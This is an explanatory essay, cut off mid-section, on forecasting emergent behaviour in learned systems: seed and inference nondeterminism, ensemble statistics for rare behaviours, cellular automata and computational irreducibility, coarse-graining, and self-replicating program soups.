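# Predictability of emergent behaviour in learned systems across random seeds and long runs

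## Seeds, runs and what a forecast can be about

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that nobody wrote into its rules or training objective and that appears only at some scale or after some time. The textbook examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by one simple rule. Some grow patterns so intricate that the only known way to find the thousandth step is to compute the 999 before it. Large neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots, also have emergent behaviour. Their developers choose an architecture, data and a training objective, but learn what the finished model does only by testing it. Training involves chance, so the same choices produce a different model each time. A finished model may then work for hours or days at a stretch, in many thousands of separate conversations and tasks.

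If a tiny difference at the start changes what a learned system does later, perhaps no one can predict anything about it without running it. Or perhaps we can predict what share of runs will go wrong, but not the exact course of any one run.

A run is one complete execution of a simulation, a training process or an agent's deployment. An agent is a language model that plans, uses tools and acts on what the tools return. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Computers usually make these choices with a pseudo-random number generator rather than physical chance. The generator is a deterministic procedure that turns the seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers, so the same seed always gives the same stream.

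### Training time and generation time

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds the network a small batch of examples, measures the error, and works out which direction to move each weight to reduce that error. It moves each weight a small step that way, then goes on to the next batch. In the simplest version, one update is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of the seed by comparing ten training runs at each of five model sizes, with 143,000 updates in each run.

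The seed usually fixes both the random starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive. Some researchers give each its own seed. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) uses a "model seed", which changes the network that training starts from, and a "data seed", which changes the influences that act on it during training. For a language model of 300 million weights, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of the final error is 0.0082 when both seeds vary, 0.0076 when only the starting weights vary and 0.0072 when only the data order varies. Each figure comes from five models, too few to rank the two sources. But varying either one alone produced most of the spread, as one would expect if a single small difference is enough to make training go differently and a second adds little.

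An image generator in *The FID Lottery* (2026) shows a weaker form of the same overlap. Besides its random starting weights and data order, its training draws fresh random noise at every step. A standard score of image quality had a spread of 0.438 between runs when everything varied, 0.336 when only the noise varied, 0.294 when only the starting weights varied and 0.221 when only the data order varied. If the three sources had acted independently, their variances would have added to give a spread of about 0.50.

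A model's weights stop changing when training ends. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) therefore treats training and generation as processes with separate time scales. A time step in training is one update of the weights, while a time step in generation is one token (a word or part of a word) produced by the finished model.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run, gives a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. The model gives them scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the total, which gives 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The program then draws a pseudo-random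 number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.63 selects the lookup, and a draw of 0.64 selects escalation. The program can also divide the scores by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the lookup's probability to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45%. At zero, the program normally skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token.

Each chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes the next probabilities from the longer text, so changing one token alters the probabilities of everything after it. In a chatbot, this may change only the wording. If an agent escalates a case instead of looking up the order, it gets a different result back and continues from there. The possible continuations are too numerous to list in advance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about $10^{94}$ continuations of twenty tokens.

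Small differences can thus grow during training or during generation. Those that arise in training are stored in the weights and carry over to every later deployment of that model, while those that arise in generation are confined to one run unless the agent leaves something behind for the next, such as an edited file.

Besides seeds and sampling, rounding in the hardware can make runs differ, even at temperature zero. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The probabilities then differ in their last digits, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change which token is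 chosen when the top two are almost equally likely.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) provides the clearest demonstration. The company prompted a large open model with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in every text. At the 103rd, where the model was stating Feynman's birthplace, 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and further splits followed. After the engineers rewrote the low-level routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical.

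So no chance was involved, in the strict sense. The server would have given the same answer to the same batch, but no user knows what the other users are sending. Making the answers identical slows generation, which took 42 seconds in a test on a smaller model, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same remedy in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Rounding may matter less in training. *The FID Lottery* includes 24 repeats with every seed fixed, so that only rounding could vary, and finds that rounding does not drive the spread between runs.

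A seed makes a run repeatable only if everything else is the same. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed does not stop a web page or a customer database from changing while an agent works.

### One run or many

A single-run forecast predicts what one particular run will do. An ensemble forecast predicts the distribution of outcomes over many runs, for example the share that show a behaviour.

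In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered that very slight differences in starting conditions can produce very different weather. Nobody can observe every detail of the atmosphere, so forecasters run the same model many times from slightly different starting states. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses 51 of them, according to its *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts*. According to the Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?*, forecasters have more confidence in a particular event when the results agree, and the spread of the results is a measure of the uncertainty.

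Climate is the statistics of weather over long periods, and these statistics remain predictable even after a forecast of the weather itself has failed. The IPCC's *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007) gives the example of a slight early change that might alter the day a storm arrives but leave the region's average temperature and rainfall about the same. It also compares climate to life expectancy. Nobody can predict the age at which a particular man will die, but the average for men in industrialised countries was about 75.

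According to *Committor Functions for Climate Phenomena at the Predictability Margin* (2021), climate statistics over very long times should not depend on the starting state. Climate science relies on this condition to use one long simulation in place of many short ones, since the long simulation passes through every kind of weather. Trained networks may not meet the condition. A training run ends with one model, and further training is not guaranteed to bring that model to what another seed would have produced. Evidence about the spread between models therefore has to come from separate runs.

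Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) drew the matching distinction for language models in *The MultiBERTs*, separating the "artifact", a single trained model, from the "procedure" that made it. Testing one model supports claims about that artifact, but claims about the procedure require several models, so the team trained BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times.

Forecasts of a single run can fail for reasons that are easy to confuse. The system may be sensitive to initial conditions, meaning that a very small change at the start leads to a very different later state. It may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds its later state with substantially less work than simulating every step. Or it may be random, meaning that its starting state does not determine the outcome, even if that state is known exactly.

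Measuring the starting state more precisely helps when a system is sensitive to initial conditions, but not when it is irreducible, because a forecaster who knows the start perfectly may still have to compute every step. A seeded training run on controlled hardware is not random in this sense, since anyone with the seed, the code and the data could repeat it exactly, but repeating the run is not forecasting it. Even an irreducible system may become predictable under coarse-graining, which simplifies a description by merging many detailed states into one. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, give the example of air in a room, whose pressure obeys a short formula even though nobody can follow its molecules.

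### How many runs it takes

The number of runs limits how reliable an ensemble forecast can be. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of runs and the runs are independent, the probability that it appears in none of $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. A behaviour that appears in one run in ten will therefore be absent from all runs of a ten-run ensemble about 35% of the time.

The same formula bounds the rate $p$ of a behaviour that has not occurred in $n$ runs. The probability of no occurrences is 5% when $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Any higher rate would make a record of no occurrences even less likely, so this value is the 95% upper bound.

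| Runs, none showing the behaviour | 95% upper bound on its rate | Chance of missing a 10% behaviour | Chance of missing a 1% behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 90% |
| 25 | 11% | 7% | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Three runs without a behaviour are thus compatible with most runs showing it. When the behaviour is absent from all $n$ runs, and $n is at least a few dozen, the 95% upper bound on its rate is close to $3/n$. A 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once takes 299 runs if it occurs in 1% of runs, and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. One occurrence in ten runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

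Estimating average performance takes far fewer runs than estimating how often a rare failure occurs, so five runs can be plenty for the first and nearly useless for the second. The uncertainty of a mean is the spread between runs divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For the five models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the spread is 0.0082, so the average final error is known to within about 0.004.

All of this assumes independent runs, but researchers can lose that independence by accident. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the seed set the starting weights but was never passed to the code that shuffles the data. All three "seeds" in each comparison therefore saw the training examples in the same order, so the runs could not show how behaviour varies with that order. The paper notes the problem and treats the reported spread as a lower bound.

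Counting samples from one model as separate training runs is a mistake. If someone samples a finished model 1,000 times and never sees a behaviour, the 0.3% bound holds for that model on those prompts. The training procedure has still been run only once, and one run without the behaviour gives an upper bound of 95%. Training runs also need far more computing than samples. Each of the 25 models of Sellam and colleagues took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, and even if none of them showed the behaviour, the bound would fall only to 11%. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because they lacked the computing resources for larger models. A frontier model may have only one full training run to study, in which case the ensemble has to consist of smaller models, and the forecast must assume that the larger one resembles them.

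### Three possible answers

One answer is that forecasting is impossible in principle because trained systems are like the most intricate cellular automata, and people can find out what they do only by running them. This claim is modest if it concerns the exact text of one conversation, but serious if it extends to ensemble forecasts, because then even knowing the share of runs that showed a behaviour would not help anyone predict the next hundred runs.

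The opposite view is that forecasting statistics over runs is enough, as it is for climate. Some evidence from *PolyPythias* fits this view. Average accuracy was generally consistent from seed to seed, although the models often disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

How well one training run predicts another may depend on the kind of behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the starting weights or the data order did not affect accuracy on familiar kinds of data. On unfamiliar data, the same changes often moved accuracy by 10% or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90%. Testing one of those networks only on familiar data would have given a good forecast of the next network's accuracy on familiar data, but hardly any idea of how it would handle unfamiliar data.

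## Cellular automata: exact futures and coarse-grained ones

The idea that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them comes from the study of cellular automata. The simplest kind, an elementary cellular automaton, is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives a new colour for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Each rule is named by reading its eight new colours as a binary number. For example, Rule 110 has the new colours 01101110, which is the binary form of the decimal number 110.

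| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour under Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New colour under Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a white row has one black cell, and Rule 110 applies. The black cell is in the middle of the pattern 010, so it stays black. The cell to its left is in the middle of 001 and turns black, while the cell to its right is in the middle of 100 and stays white. All the other cells have the pattern 000 and stay white too. The next row therefore has two black cells, and the same procedure gives the rows after it:

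```
step 0         1
step 1        11
step 2       111
step 3      1101
step 4     11111
step 5    110001
```

After a few hundred steps, the picture contains small structures that drift across a regular background and collide, though these are not apparent from the table of eight colours.

### Wolfram's classes and his argument

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram sorts cellular automata into four classes by what they do from random starts. In class 1, almost every start leads to the same uniform row. In Rule 128, for example, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. In class 2, the row settles into simple structures that stay fixed or repeat every few steps. Class 3 looks random, apart from triangles and other small shapes. Class 4 mixes order and randomness, with localised structures that move and interact in complicated ways, as in Rule 110. Wolfram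 first drew these distinctions in 1983 by looking at thousands of pictures. He also shows a few borderline rules that do not fit squarely into any class.

In classes 1 and 2, a short simulation shows what a long one would do. Wolfram argues that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) explains the difference by considering the work needed to find the colour of one cell after $t$ steps. The number $t$ is short to write down, as even a million has only twenty binary digits. For a simple automaton, finding the colour takes about as much work as reading the question, while for an irreducible one the work grows with $t$ itself.

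Wolfram's argument starts from the fact that a universal system can imitate any computer, given the right starting state. Suppose some method could always forecast a universal automaton faster than the automaton runs. The method is a computation, so the automaton can imitate it, and the method would then have to run faster than an imitation of itself. Wolfram concludes that no method can systematically forecast a universal system faster than the system runs.

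This argument leaves two gaps. It covers only methods that work for every start, so there may still be quick methods for many starts. The second gap is that imitation takes time. In the original proof that Rule 110 is universal, the imitation was exponentially slower than the computer it imitated, which left room for a large shortcut. A 2006 construction reduced the slowdown to a polynomial one, which showed that forecasting Rule 110 is P-complete. This means that if many processors in parallel could find a cell's colour in a number of rounds that grew only with the number of digits in $t$, they could speed up every efficiently solvable problem in the same way. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

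Matthew Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal, published in 2004, requires a very specific starting state. The background is a pattern 14 cells wide that repeats every seven steps. Stationary structures represent the data, moving ones carry the instructions and act as a clock, and the distances between them must be exact. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules with a direct proof of universality, although the result carries over to close relatives such as its mirror image.

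Wolfram's broader claims about class 3 and class 4 automata are conjectures. In 1985 he "strongly suspected" that class 4 automata are generally universal, and he expected most of class 3 to be irreducible. He later based his case on the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations of the same sophistication. If so, a forecaster's computer has no computational advantage over the system it is forecasting. The principle is still a hypothesis, and irreducibility has not been proved even for Rule 30, a class 3 rule whose output is disordered enough that Mathematica has used it to generate random numbers. Wolfram has offered $30,000 for solutions to three problems about Rule 30, one of which is whether finding the $n$th cell of its central column always takes at least about $n$ computational steps.

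### A sensitive automaton with a shortcut

Rule 90 is also in class 3, and from a random start it looks as disordered as its neighbours in that class. Yet its future is easy to compute. A cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, an operation called exclusive-or and written $\oplus$. If $x_i(t)$ is the colour of cell $i$ at step $t$, then

$$x_i(t+1) = x_{i-1}(t) \oplus x_{i+1}(t).$$

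Applying the rule twice gives

$$x_i(t+2) = x_{i-2}(t) \oplus x_i(t) \oplus x_i(t) \oplus x_{i+2}(t) = x_{i-2}(t) \oplus x_{i+2}(t),$$

because the middle cell enters twice and the exclusive-or of anything with itself is 0. So two steps of Rule 90 are the same as one step with neighbours twice as far away. The same cancellation works for four steps, then eight, and in general

$$x_i(t+2^k) = x_{i-2^k}(t) \oplus x_{i+2^k}(t).$$

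A forecaster can reach step 1,000 in six jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps. Each cell's colour at that step depends on only 64 cells of the starting row. Plain simulation would have to compute a triangle of a million cells to find that colour.

If we flip a single cell in the starting row, the pattern of cells that differ between the two runs also follows Rule 90, as if it had started from a single black cell. After $t$ steps the difference has spread $t$ cells to each side. The number of differing cells is 2 raised to the number of 1s in the binary form of $t$, so 1,024 cells differ at step 1,023 but only two at step 1,024, each 1,024 cells from the flip.

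Rule 90 is therefore sensitive to initial conditions but not irreducible. Any cell at step 1,024 depends on only two cells in the starting row, so it can be computed from them in one operation. If one of those two is unknown and equally likely to be black or white, no amount of computing power can predict the later cell with better than even odds. Wolfram likewise separates irreducibility from the sensitivity that chaos theory describes.

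The ensemble forecast for Rule 90 is even easier. If fair coin tosses set the colours of the starting row, every later row also has the statistics of fair coin tosses.

Wolfram knew of such shortcuts. One of his examples is an automaton with ten colours whose rows are the decimal digits of successive powers of 2. Its pattern looks complex, but the binary digits of $n$ give a fast way to compute row $n$. Wolfram strongly suspects that systems like this are very rare, but this is hard to check because an automaton with an undiscovered shortcut looks just like one with none.

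### Patterns that may never settle

Questions about the distant future can be harder than questions about a given step. The Game of Life, which John Conway devised around 1970, runs on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Even small patterns can take a long time to settle. The R-pentomino, which starts with five live cells, takes 1,103 steps.

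Some patterns travel across the grid, and others send out a steady stream of travelling ones. Conway and his colleagues showed that such streams can carry signals and that their collisions can perform logic, which is enough to build a universal computer. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, another program could use it to predict its own behaviour and then do the opposite. A Life pattern can run any chosen program and destroy itself if that program stops. No method can therefore determine, for every pattern, whether it will die out, because that method would also solve Turing's problem.

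Watching the pattern can confirm that it dies out, but not that it will survive forever. A pattern still active at step ten million may die out later, and Wolfram pointed out in a 1985 paper that there is no upper limit on how long an observer might have to wait.

The proof needs an unlimited grid. A grid of $N$ cells has only $2^N$ possible states, so it must repeat one within $2^N$ steps and then loop. The fate of any pattern on such a grid can therefore be found in principle, but a ten-by-ten grid already has about $10^{30}$ states. Wolfram notes that the problem is PSPACE-complete for universal automata on finite grids. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, so there is presumably no fast general method.

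Life still has regular statistics. On a large grid filled at random, the activity dies down over some thousands of steps and leaves scattered debris. Most of the objects are blocks (squares of four cells that never change), blinkers (rows of three that alternate between horizontal and vertical) and beehives (rings of six). Their proportions barely change from one large random start to another, and live cells eventually cover a little under 3% of the grid. So an ensemble forecast of the debris can be good even though there is no general way to predict the fate of a single pattern.

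These figures are measurements that no theorem supports, and they apply to the grid sizes and running times people have tried. An infinite random grid would contain every finite pattern somewhere, including enormous ones that build copies of themselves. Nobody knows whether these self-copying patterns would eventually overrun the ordinary debris.

Langton's ant, introduced by Christopher Langton in 1986, shows that even a long observation can be misleading. The ant moves over a grid of white and black cells. It turns right on a white cell and left on a black one, then flips the cell's colour and moves forward one cell. On an all-white grid it makes a few small symmetrical figures and then wanders in apparent disorder for about 10,000 steps. Then it starts to build a "highway", a sequence of 104 moves that it repeats forever as it travels diagonally away. An observer who stopped at step 5,000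 would have no reason to expect this. Similarly, in soups of random computer programs, programs that copy themselves can take over after a long quiet period.

Every finite starting pattern that people have tried has eventually led to a highway, but nobody has proved that all of them do. There is a proof of a weaker result, that the ant never stays within a bounded region. If it did, it would visit some cells infinitely often. The topmost row of these cells has a rightmost cell, which we can call the corner. The ant turns at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical, and it enters any given cell either always horizontally or always vertically. It must therefore always enter the corner from the left, or always from below. To stay inside the region, it would have to turn the same way on every visit. But the corner changes colour each time, so the ant turns the other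 way on the next visit and leaves. This argument gives a correct forecast for every start without simulation, though it does not show where the ant will go or when.

### Israeli and Goldenfeld's reply

The proof about the ant works because it predicts less than the exact path. Israeli and Goldenfeld made a similar but more general reply to Wolfram in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They argued that his pessimism about physics assumes forecasters want infinite precision, whereas physicists usually want coarse-grained or statistical information. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), reports how often such information has simpler dynamics of its own.

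They divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells and replace each block with a single coarse cell. A function $P$ gives the colour of the coarse cell for each possible block, and it must merge at least some blocks, so that information is lost. The coarse row must then follow a rule of its own. If $f_A$ is one step of the original automaton and $f_B$ one step of the coarse one, every starting row $a$ must satisfy

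$$P(f_A^{\,N}(a)) = f_B(P(a)).$$

On the left, the original automaton runs for $N$ steps and the resulting row is coarse-grained. On the right, the starting row is coarse-grained first, and the coarse automaton then runs for one step. If both routes always give the same row, a forecaster who wants only the coarse picture can discard the details at the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld require exact agreement, so they check every group of three neighbouring blocks. If two groups look the same after coarse-graining, the blocks they produce must also match after coarse-graining.

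Rule 146 shows how this can succeed for a class 3 automaton. Under this rule, a white cell turns black if exactly one neighbour is black, and a black cell stays black only if both neighbours are. Each block of three cells becomes one coarse cell, which is black if all three are black and white otherwise. Three adjacent black cells can only have come from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. Three steps of Rule 146 therefore act on the coarse cells as one step of Rule 128, which is in class 1. This gives a formula for the coarse future, in which a coarse cell is black after $t$ coarse steps exactly when all $2t+1$ coarse cells centred on it started black.

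To see how common such cases are, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched all 256 rules. For coarse automata with two colours, they tried every possible merging for blocks of two cells (14 mergings), three cells (254) and four cells (65,534). To find coarse automata with more colours, they merged two kinds of block, then merged any others that consistency required, and counted the attempt as a failure if all the blocks ended up as one colour.

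Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. They failed with 16, which were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetrical versions, which swap left and right or black and white. Twelve of these are in class 3, but Rule 154 and its symmetrical versions are in class 2, so the failures include some rules that behave simply. Israeli and Goldenfeld do not know whether the failures come from limited computing power or something deeper, though they suspect limited computing power. They never found a simple rule that became complex through coarse-graining.

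Rule 110 is the most important case because it has been proved universal. Coarse-graining it in blocks of six cells reduces the 64 possible blocks to 63 symbols, and using blocks of twelve eliminates more than a quarter of the 4,096 possible blocks. These mergers remove only distinctions that have no effect on the long-run behaviour. The resulting automaton is somewhat more compact but just as hard to forecast as Rule 110.

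They also found a coarse version that is completely predictable. No row produces the sequence 01010 under Rule 110, so it can appear only at the start. If a coarse cell is black for a block 01010 and white for every other block, the coarse cells follow Rule 0, so they are all white after one coarse step and stay white. The forecast is correct for every start, but we learn from it only that 01010 will not come back. Sornette and Osorio describe the coarse-grained Rule 110 as "relatively simple and predictable", which makes the result sound more useful than it is.

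A similar objection applies to Rule 146. Its coarse version tracks the solid black stretches as they shrink but turns all the disordered activity white, so it loses the information about the disorder. Changing a few cells within a block can affect a growing stretch of the original row without changing the coarse row at all. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that whether lost information counts as redundant depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

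Other coarse versions keep more of the information people might want. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, where each black cell is a car that moves right if the space ahead is empty. Its three-colour coarse version distinguishes empty road, flowing traffic and jams, and tracks where each one moves. Israeli and Goldenfeld also studied a universal automaton with 14 colours whose designers had left part of its rule table undefined. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with a rule that leaves the cell unchanged, and found a four-colour coarse version that shows three kinds of lasting structure and never changes. This predicts something less trivial about a universal system than the absence of 01010, but it still omits the system's computation.

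The condition on $P$ is very demanding, yet with blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a two-colour coarse version. Of the four-colour automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld generated at random, only about one in 16 million did. They explain the difference by saying that the rule for blocks is far from random. Its table has $2^{3N}$ entries for blocks of $N$ cells, but all of them follow from the eight colours in the original rule's table, so the table gets longer as the blocks grow without gaining information. In experiments with other automata, those whose tables had less information for their size were more likely to have a coarse version, even when the experiment excluded lopsided mergers such as the one that singles out 01010. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale, and they offer numerical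 evidence but no proof.

### Whether irreducible means unpredictable

Philosophers have used irreducibility to define emergence. Mark Bedau calls a property of a system weakly emergent if nobody can derive it except by simulating the interactions of its parts. On this view emergence is objective, because no forecaster, however intelligent, could predict the property without running the simulation.

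Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only if the forecaster must cover every case, look infinitely far ahead, or be perfectly precise. Turing's theorem excludes a single method for all programs, but many separate methods could each handle a broad group of them. Definitions of irreducibility based on how fast the work grows have a similar weakness, because they compare methods only in the long run. He illustrates this with programs that count bacteria after $n$ rounds of doubling. One adds a single bacterium at a time and needs $2^n - 1$ additions, while another doubles the total and needs a number of operations proportional to $n$. The first is impractically slow for large $n$, but until $n = 10$ it finishes before an inefficient version of the second. People also routinely find good approximate solutions to many problems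 that have no known fast exact solution.

Scientific predictions are never perfect in any of these respects, so Tabatabaei Ghomi treats prediction as a matter of degree. Weather forecasters already do this with the Brier score, which is useful even when they don't forecast every day exactly. It averages the squared difference between the probabilities they gave and what happened, so 0 is best. If two forecasters are each right on six of ten rainy days, the one who claimed 60% confidence every day scores 0.48 and the one who claimed 90% scores 0.66.

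This creates a dilemma for Bedau's account. If prediction has to be perfect, every natural system is unpredictable and therefore emergent, so the word no longer distinguishes anything. If prediction can be imperfect, an irreducible system may still be predictable.

The argument shows that irreducibility does not imply unpredictability, but not that an acceptable approximate forecast exists for any particular system. Tabatabaei Ghomi goes further at one point and claims that irreducibility, however defined, disappears under coarse-graining. Israeli and Goldenfeld's results do not support that claim, because they could not coarse-grain 16 rules and their 63-symbol version of Rule 110 is as hard to forecast as the original. Wolfram's 1985 position was also milder than the one philosophers built on it. He ended his paper by allowing that simpler computations might still answer some questions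 about irreducible systems.

### What a trained network would need

The strong claim carries over to a trained network only if the network's behaviour depends on long computations that have no shortcuts. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so the long computations would have to come from training or from long stretches of generation. An agent that can write and run programs can simulate any computer, within the limits of its memory, so there is probably no practical method for predicting what it will do for every possible prompt. But universality requires only that some starting states lead to hard computations, and the ones in Cook's proof are elaborate constructions. The strong claim requires hard computations to be common among the seeds and prompts that people actually use, and to affect the behaviour in question.

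That behaviour would also have to resist coarse-graining. People want to know whether an agent will finish the task or delete a file it should have kept, and they rarely need the exact text it will produce. The claim would hold for such a question only if every description detailed enough to answer it took about as much computation as the full run. Israeli and Goldenfeld's success in coarse-graining automata is weak evidence against this, because their explanation depends on a tiny rule that applies identically to every cell, whereas a large network has billions of weights with different values. Even a transformer trained to predict a cellular automaton need not have weights as simple as the automaton's rule.

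Ensemble forecasts could still work even if both conditions held. Irreducibility means that nobody can get the result of a run without carrying it out, but a developer can carry out a hundred runs and count the results. If the next hundred runs start from the same distribution of conditions and last equally long, the first hundred are a fair guide to them. The strong claim would defeat this kind of forecast only if the share of runs that show a behaviour changed between testing and use. This could happen because the deployed system meets conditions that the tests left out, or because it runs for longer than anyone tested and a new behaviour appears late, as the ant's highway does after 10,000 steps.

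## Self-replicating programs in a thousand random soups

On a white grid, Langton's ant always starts building its highway at the same step because its rule is deterministic. Soups of random computer programs also change abruptly after a long quiet period, but at a different time in each run. One team has run such a soup a thousand times with the same settings, which lets us compare forecasting one run with forecasting many.

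The soup in "Computational Life", a 2024 paper by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google, contains $2^{17}$ (131,072) programs, each of which begins as a tape of 64 random bytes. A few of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in BFF, a variant of the deliberately tiny programming language Brainfuck, and the rest do nothing. The instructions move two heads along the tape, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code. They sit on the same tape as the data, so a program can rewrite itself while it runs.

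The simulator picks two programs at random and joins them end to end into a 128-byte tape. It runs the tape as a single program, with a step limit to stop endless loops. Then it cuts the tape in the middle and puts both halves, with any changes, back into the soup. Now and then it also replaces a byte at random. An epoch is one round of pairings across the whole soup, or about 65,000 interactions if every program takes part once.

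Ordinary evolutionary algorithms use a fitness function to score candidates and select which ones to copy. This experiment has no fitness function, and the simulator never copies a program. A program can multiply only if its own instructions write its bytes over its partner's.

At first hardly anything happens. In a seven-instruction version that Agüera y Arcas describes in Antikythera's *Origins*, only 2.7% of random bytes are instructions, or fewer than two per 64-byte tape on average. But once a tape contains a loop that copies all its bytes onto its neighbour, there can be two such tapes, then four, and before long they may fill most of the soup.

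The team detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, as a zip program compresses a file. The eight megabytes of the starting soup barely shrink, because random bytes contain almost no repetition. A soup full of copies shrinks a great deal, because the compressor can store a sequence once and then refer back to it. A soup full of zeros would also shrink, so the team compared the compressed size with the size expected from the frequencies of single bytes. Both figures are small for zeros, but only the compressed size is small for copies of a varied program, so a sudden gap between the two marks a takeover.

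### Forty per cent in 16,000 epochs

The 1,000 runs differed only in their seeds. A self-replicator took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of them, and almost at once in a few. The other 600 or so had no takeover by the end.

A takeover cannot happen until a working copy loop arises, and whether one arises depends on which tapes meet and in what order. The seed determines all of this, but nobody knows a faster way to find out when a takeover will happen than to run the soup. This does not prove that the soup is computationally irreducible.

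The share of runs in which self-replicators take over is much easier to forecast than which runs they will be. With 1,000 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval around 40% goes from about 37% to 43%. If another hundred soups were run for 16,000 epochs, we could expect between 30 and 50 takeovers.

Forecasting beyond 16,000 epochs takes an assumption about the hazard rate, which is the chance per epoch of a takeover in a soup that has not yet had one. If this rate is a constant $\lambda$, the share of soups still quiet after $t$ epochs is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Since 60% were quiet at 16,000 epochs,

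$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.6}{16{,}000} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about 3.2 in 100,000 per epoch. Half of all soups would then have changed by about epoch 22,000, and 90% by about epoch 72,000, when $e^{-\lambda t}$ falls to 0.1.

A constant rate also makes a soup's history useless for predicting its future. A soup that has gone 16,000 epochs without a takeover has the same 40% chance of one in the next 16,000 as a fresh soup. Even a forecaster who knew $\lambda$ exactly could say only that a given soup has an 80% chance of a takeover between epochs 3,300 and 72,000.

 

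The constant rate is an assumption, and other assumptions fit the 40% figure equally well. The table compares a constant rate with one that falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ and one that rises in proportion to $t$, each set to give 40% at epoch 16,000.

| Hazard rate | Takeovers in the first 100 epochs, per 1,000 runs | Takeovers in the first 1,000 epochs, per 1,000 runs | Epoch by which 90% have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
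| Falling | 40 | 120 | 325,000 |
| Constant | 3 | 31 | 72,000 |
| Rising from zero | 0.02 | 2 | 34,000 |

A few takeovers came almost at once, about as many as a constant rate would produce, which is evidence against a rate that starts at zero. But the rate could still start above zero and then climb. Antikythera's chapter describes a steady rise in the amount of computation before replicators take over, so an old soup without a takeover may be closer to one than a new soup is. If the rate does climb, replicators would take over 90% of soups before epoch 72,000.

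Only longer runs can show what happens after epoch 16,000. More runs of the same length would reduce the sampling error in the 40%, but that error moves the estimated epoch for reaching 90% only between about 66,000 and 80,000, while the choice of hazard rate moves it between 34,000 and 325,000.

### First appearance and takeover

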